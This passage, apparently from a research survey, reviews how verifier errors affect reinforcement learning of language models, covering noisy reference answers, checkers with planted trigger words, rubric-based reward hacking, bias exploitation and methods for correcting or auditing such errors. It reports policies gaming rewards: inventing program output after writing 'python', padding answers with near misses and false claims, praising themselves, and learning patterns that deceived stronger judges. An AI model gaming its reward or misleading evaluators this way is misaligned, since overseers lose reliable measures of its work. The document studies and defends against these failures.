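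Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that errors in the reference answers make training less effective. Earlier work had reported that a model trained only on wrong answers to mathematics problems did almost as well as one trained on right answers. Zhu and Kang first removed the supposedly wrong answers that were right or could not be trusted to be wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the remaining 12,769 wrong answers scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than the same model trained on right answers, and no better than when it was rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

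Training on people's mistakes caused similar losses. In a sample of 600 questions that ask a model to write a database query, 372 of the reference queries were wrong. Five models trained on the original sample scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on a corrected version.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues added errors to a program that checks sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows the percentage of new sums that two models got right on the first attempt after training.

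| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

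Random errors and systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every response received a reward by about step 50, so the advantages vanished and progress stopped. The trigger word "python" did far more damage than "Certainly" because the models learned to write a short program and then invent its output, whereas responses beginning with "Certainly" contained ordinary, mostly correct arithmetic.

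### Whether the policy can reproduce the error

*Checking the Checkers* argues that distinguishing kinds of error reconciles most of these results. The probability of a *random* error depends only on whether the response is right. The probability of a *systematic* error also depends on some other property of the response, such as its format. An *exploitable* error is a systematic false acceptance that the policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. According to the survey, harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

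Egashira and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They trained OLMo3-7B with each of 51 short phrases as the trigger, and measured whether responses containing the phrase were better or worse than average before training. Common phrases found mostly in worse responses caused a collapse. For example, "reason step by" led the model to repeat the prompt instead of answering. Phrases found mostly in better responses, such as "to the result", usually made progress stop at a lower level, but the model kept its existing abilities. Rarer phrases found in worse responses, such as "let me verify", had little effect because the model stopped using them before it could benefit.

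The checker's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. When the checker accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, it made fewer errors at the start than when it accepted both, but the models ended up worse. A checker that rejected every answer in English at first rejected nearly everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to write text that the language detector misidentified, and both then learned arithmetic.

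Some language-model verifiers also accept empty or content-free replies, and policies trained on their verdicts can end up writing little else.

Zhu and Kang's results fit the survey's account less well. The survey lists their wrong reference answers among the errors that a policy cannot exploit, but the model did exploit them in the ordinary sense of the word. Those answers came from the model's own mistakes, and the model earned 149% more reward on them than on correct references by repeating mistakes it already tended to make.

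The model could not use the same trick on every problem. A policy that learns to write "python" earns a reward on every sum, but repeating a wrong answer that was rewarded on one mathematics problem earns nothing on the next. This may be why the model did not collapse, though it fell well short of one trained on right answers. So it matters whether the rewarded behaviour carries over to other prompts, as well as whether the policy can reproduce it.

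Error rates also matter. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as reference answers, which no policy could predict, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. With random references, the checker rejects nearly all answers, right or wrong, so J is close to zero and the verdicts contain almost no useful signal. This is consistent with the survey's claim that the kind of error determines the type of outcome and the error rate determines how severe it is.

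That rule is based on a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. In one of these studies, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of verdicts were reversed at random, although a Qwen model had tolerated 40% reversed verdicts. J was still 0.4 for the Llama model, so the theory predicted only slower learning.

### Rubric rewards with a weak and a strong verifier

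The errors in the arithmetic study were artificial and easy to name. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) instead studied the errors that verifiers make on their own. (*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing the intended task better.) They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but its verdicts did not affect training.

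Every 25 steps, the researchers took the constraints that the training verifier had begun to accept since the previous check and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training verifier | Field | Agreement with panel at the start | New acceptances that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
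| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The problem also occurred with larger policies. For those with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share for the weak medical verifier again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rise from 39% to 65% does not by itself prove that the policy learned to exploit the verifier, because the share of new acceptances that are wrong can also rise when the policy improves more slowly. Suppose that between two early checks the policy satisfies 60 more constraints and the verifier wrongly accepts another 40, so 40% of the new acceptances are wrong. If the policy later runs out of easy improvements and satisfies only 20 more between checks, while the verifier again wrongly accepts another 40, the share rises to 67%.

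The rewards are more convincing evidence. If a verifier's error rates stay fixed, its reward can rise by only J times the true improvement, and J is never more than 1. GPT-4o-mini's reward rose much more than the panel's. If the panel is roughly right, GPT-4o-mini's error rates must have changed as the policy's responses changed. Verifiers miss more errors when a stronger model writes the responses, so some of this change could have happened without the policy learning anything specific to GPT-4o-mini.

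Results on HealthBench, an external test, support the same conclusion. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end, when it reached 0.316.

GPT-5.4 sorted all 53,447 wrong acceptances from the four runs by cause. In 36.0%, the response met only part of the constraint, which Peng and colleagues called partial satisfaction. In 34.6%, the verifier gave credit for something the response had not stated. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policies therefore seem to have learned to write more near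 misses of every kind, which is harder to stop than a single trick because banning one word or format would not be enough.

### Which biases a policy discovers first

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a rubric reward to see when a policy began to exploit them. They trained Qwen3-4B with Qwen3.5-27B as the verifier, and added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a certain feature. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a special format. They tested each one on health questions from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

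The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table compares the step at which exploitation began with the odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before it began in any run. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones.

| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
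| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Special format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

On both tasks, exploitation began sooner for features that were more closely associated with good responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning makes such features more common, so the policy receives the bonus earlier. This pattern is plausible but not established, because there were only three runs per task. In the two runs without exploitation, the features (blessings on VerInstruct and the special format on HealthBench) were probably rare in those tasks.

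Exploitation spread faster when the model could produce the feature more easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the special format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. The format was the only feature that did not spread rapidly once exploitation had begun.

Of the three rewarded behaviours, self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score was 44.4 with a bonus for particular words, 43.2 with one for blessings and 36.1 with one for self-praise. Self-praise also led to the lowest score on a separate instruction-following test. This agrees with the arithmetic results, where rewarding behaviour associated with worse answers did more harm than rewarding behaviour associated with better ones. A short trial run can miss the most harmful bias, since a run of 400 steps would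 have ended before either policy began to praise itself.

A bonus of 0.5 is large for a reward that otherwise depends on rubric scores. Natural biases are presumably smaller and mixed together, so the step numbers are weak evidence of when exploitation would begin in an ordinary run.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A policy can also get a high reward for a flawed response when every verdict is correct. Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine has ten constraints, each requiring the response to mention a certain fact. A response that mentions all ten facts and adds three false claims gets full marks from a perfect verifier, because no constraint covers additional claims.

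To separate this problem from verifier error, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong verifier and had the panel compare its responses with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. The same three judges made both comparisons, so a better training verifier would not remove the conflict.

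The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on constraints that required the response to include something, and less than 9% was on constraints that required it to be correct or to leave something out. During training, the share of satisfied constraints rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Responses became much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

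This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers did not train another policy with a better-balanced rubric. The panel might also simply prefer short answers, although that would not explain the lower ratings for factual correctness. The HealthBench gains do not settle the matter, because that test's rubrics also place 76% of their weight on things that should be present.

A stronger verifier still reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 points on scientific ones. Verifier error and missing constraints therefore both contributed to the fall, and a better verifier corrects only the verifier error.

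Rubrics can also reward the appearance of careful work. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with a single rubric score for each response. The rubric gave credit for checking one's own work, and the model learned to do it excessively. In 48.1% of its attempts at problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it kept rewriting and rechecking steps, often without finishing. A single score also rewards every step in a response equally, right or wrong. In a sample of 1,000 solutions, 18.2% of the steps in those with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in those with wrong answers were right.

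Their alternative has the verifier identify the step that each verdict concerns, and applies the reward only to that step's tokens. It also calculates separate advantages from the final answer and the rubric, then adds them. This reduced the looping to 26.5% of attempts and raised average accuracy by 3.57 points for an 8B model and 2.75 points for a 32B one. Xie and colleagues argue that a response can no longer inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric. That seems too strong, because the rubric advantage still counts towards the total, and more than a quarter of attempts still looped.

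### Stronger verifiers

The most obvious remedy is a better verifier, which made a large difference in both direct comparisons here. *Checking the Checkers* also cites a study in which training with verifiers that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with verifiers that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set only roughly predicts how useful it is in training. The survey describes one verifier that was far more accurate than a standard answer-checking program but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In another study, a checklist judge produced better policies than specialised reward models did, although it was less accurate. A fixed test set contains few of the responses that a policy will write once it has adapted to the verifier.

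In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a stronger "gold-standard" judge gave much higher ratings to policies trained with verifiers that reason before they answer than to policies trained with non-reasoning verifiers. The ratings improved only if the reasoning verifiers had learned from the gold-standard judge's own reasoning and used enough reasoning themselves. However, some of the high ratings came from deception, so a high score from a stronger judge doesn't prove that a policy is better. With enough training, a policy as small as Llama 3.1 8B learned to produce patterns that misled GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. According to *Checking the Checkers*, its outputs reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test.

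### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a developer can adjust each verdict with the same formula that corrects a pass rate:

corrected reward = (verdict + specificity − 1) / J

For the example verifier, a yes becomes 1.11 and a no becomes −1.67. The expected reward is then 0.96 × 1.11 − 0.04 × 1.67, which is 1, for a good response and 0 for a bad one. Individual corrected rewards vary more than uncorrected ones, and the variation grows as J shrinks. The correction must come after the group normalisation, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel it exactly.

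A variant needs only the rate of false rejections, which a developer can estimate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected responses to a second verifier. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when a checker rejected correct answers because of their format, this variant raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain over the usual reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

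The correction assumes that all good responses have the same chance of being rejected and all bad ones the same chance of being accepted. This assumption is false when the reference answers are wrong. Zhu and Kang tested the correction in that case, and it failed even though they supplied the true error rates. Only checking and correcting the references worked. On the database queries, models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on corrected references.

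No study in the survey has tested these corrections on exploitable errors. The corrections seem unlikely to help much, because a correction based on average rates gives a response containing the trigger the same reward as a good response, and those rates change as the trigger spreads.

### Occasional trusted checks

Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a correct one on some training steps. When they used the correct checker on one step in ten, the errors that had made training plateau only delayed it. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", they needed the correct checker on every second step.

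The policy usually kept the trigger anyway and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty checker then accepted every response, so the advantages computed from its verdicts were all zero and only the steps with the correct checker still trained the policy. Using the correct checker on some steps protects the intended skill but slows training, and the finished policy may still produce the trigger. In the arithmetic study, the correct checker was a cheap program. For a medical rubric, it would have to be a physician or an expensive panel of models, and using it on every second step could cost more than the rest of the training.

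### Auditing the training run

One way to detect exploitation is to grade the policy's responses periodically with a second verifier. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps with a stronger model from a different family, and treats a widening gap between the two scores as a sign of reward hacking. A verifier that always gave ten points too many would not cause a false alarm, because the constant error would not widen the gap. The method depends on the second verifier not sharing the first one's weaknesses, which the results on reasoning judges make doubtful.

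Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second verifier. They show the policy the rubric, have it write responses, and measure how much less likely those responses would be without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In their four runs, this measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the peak in that reward. With the weak verifier, the training reward was still rising at the end, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. But the signal measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't be used to detect that the rubric is incomplete.

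Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches the training records for exploitation. It sees the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not which part of a score comes from the planted bonus. The agent compares early and late responses, guesses what the policy might be exploiting, measures how common that feature is, and narrows down when it began to spread. It found the exploitation in all six runs, and the best version's estimate of when it began was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six, probably because a single response can look normal even when the change over time is suspicious. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

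People can check more directly by labelling a random sample of the current policy's responses at several points in training. If each sample contained 100 violated constraints, a fall in the verifier's specificity from 0.80 to 0.50 would almost always be clear. They could also compare the trained policy's responses with the original model's without seeing the rubric, which could reveal a constraint missing from it.
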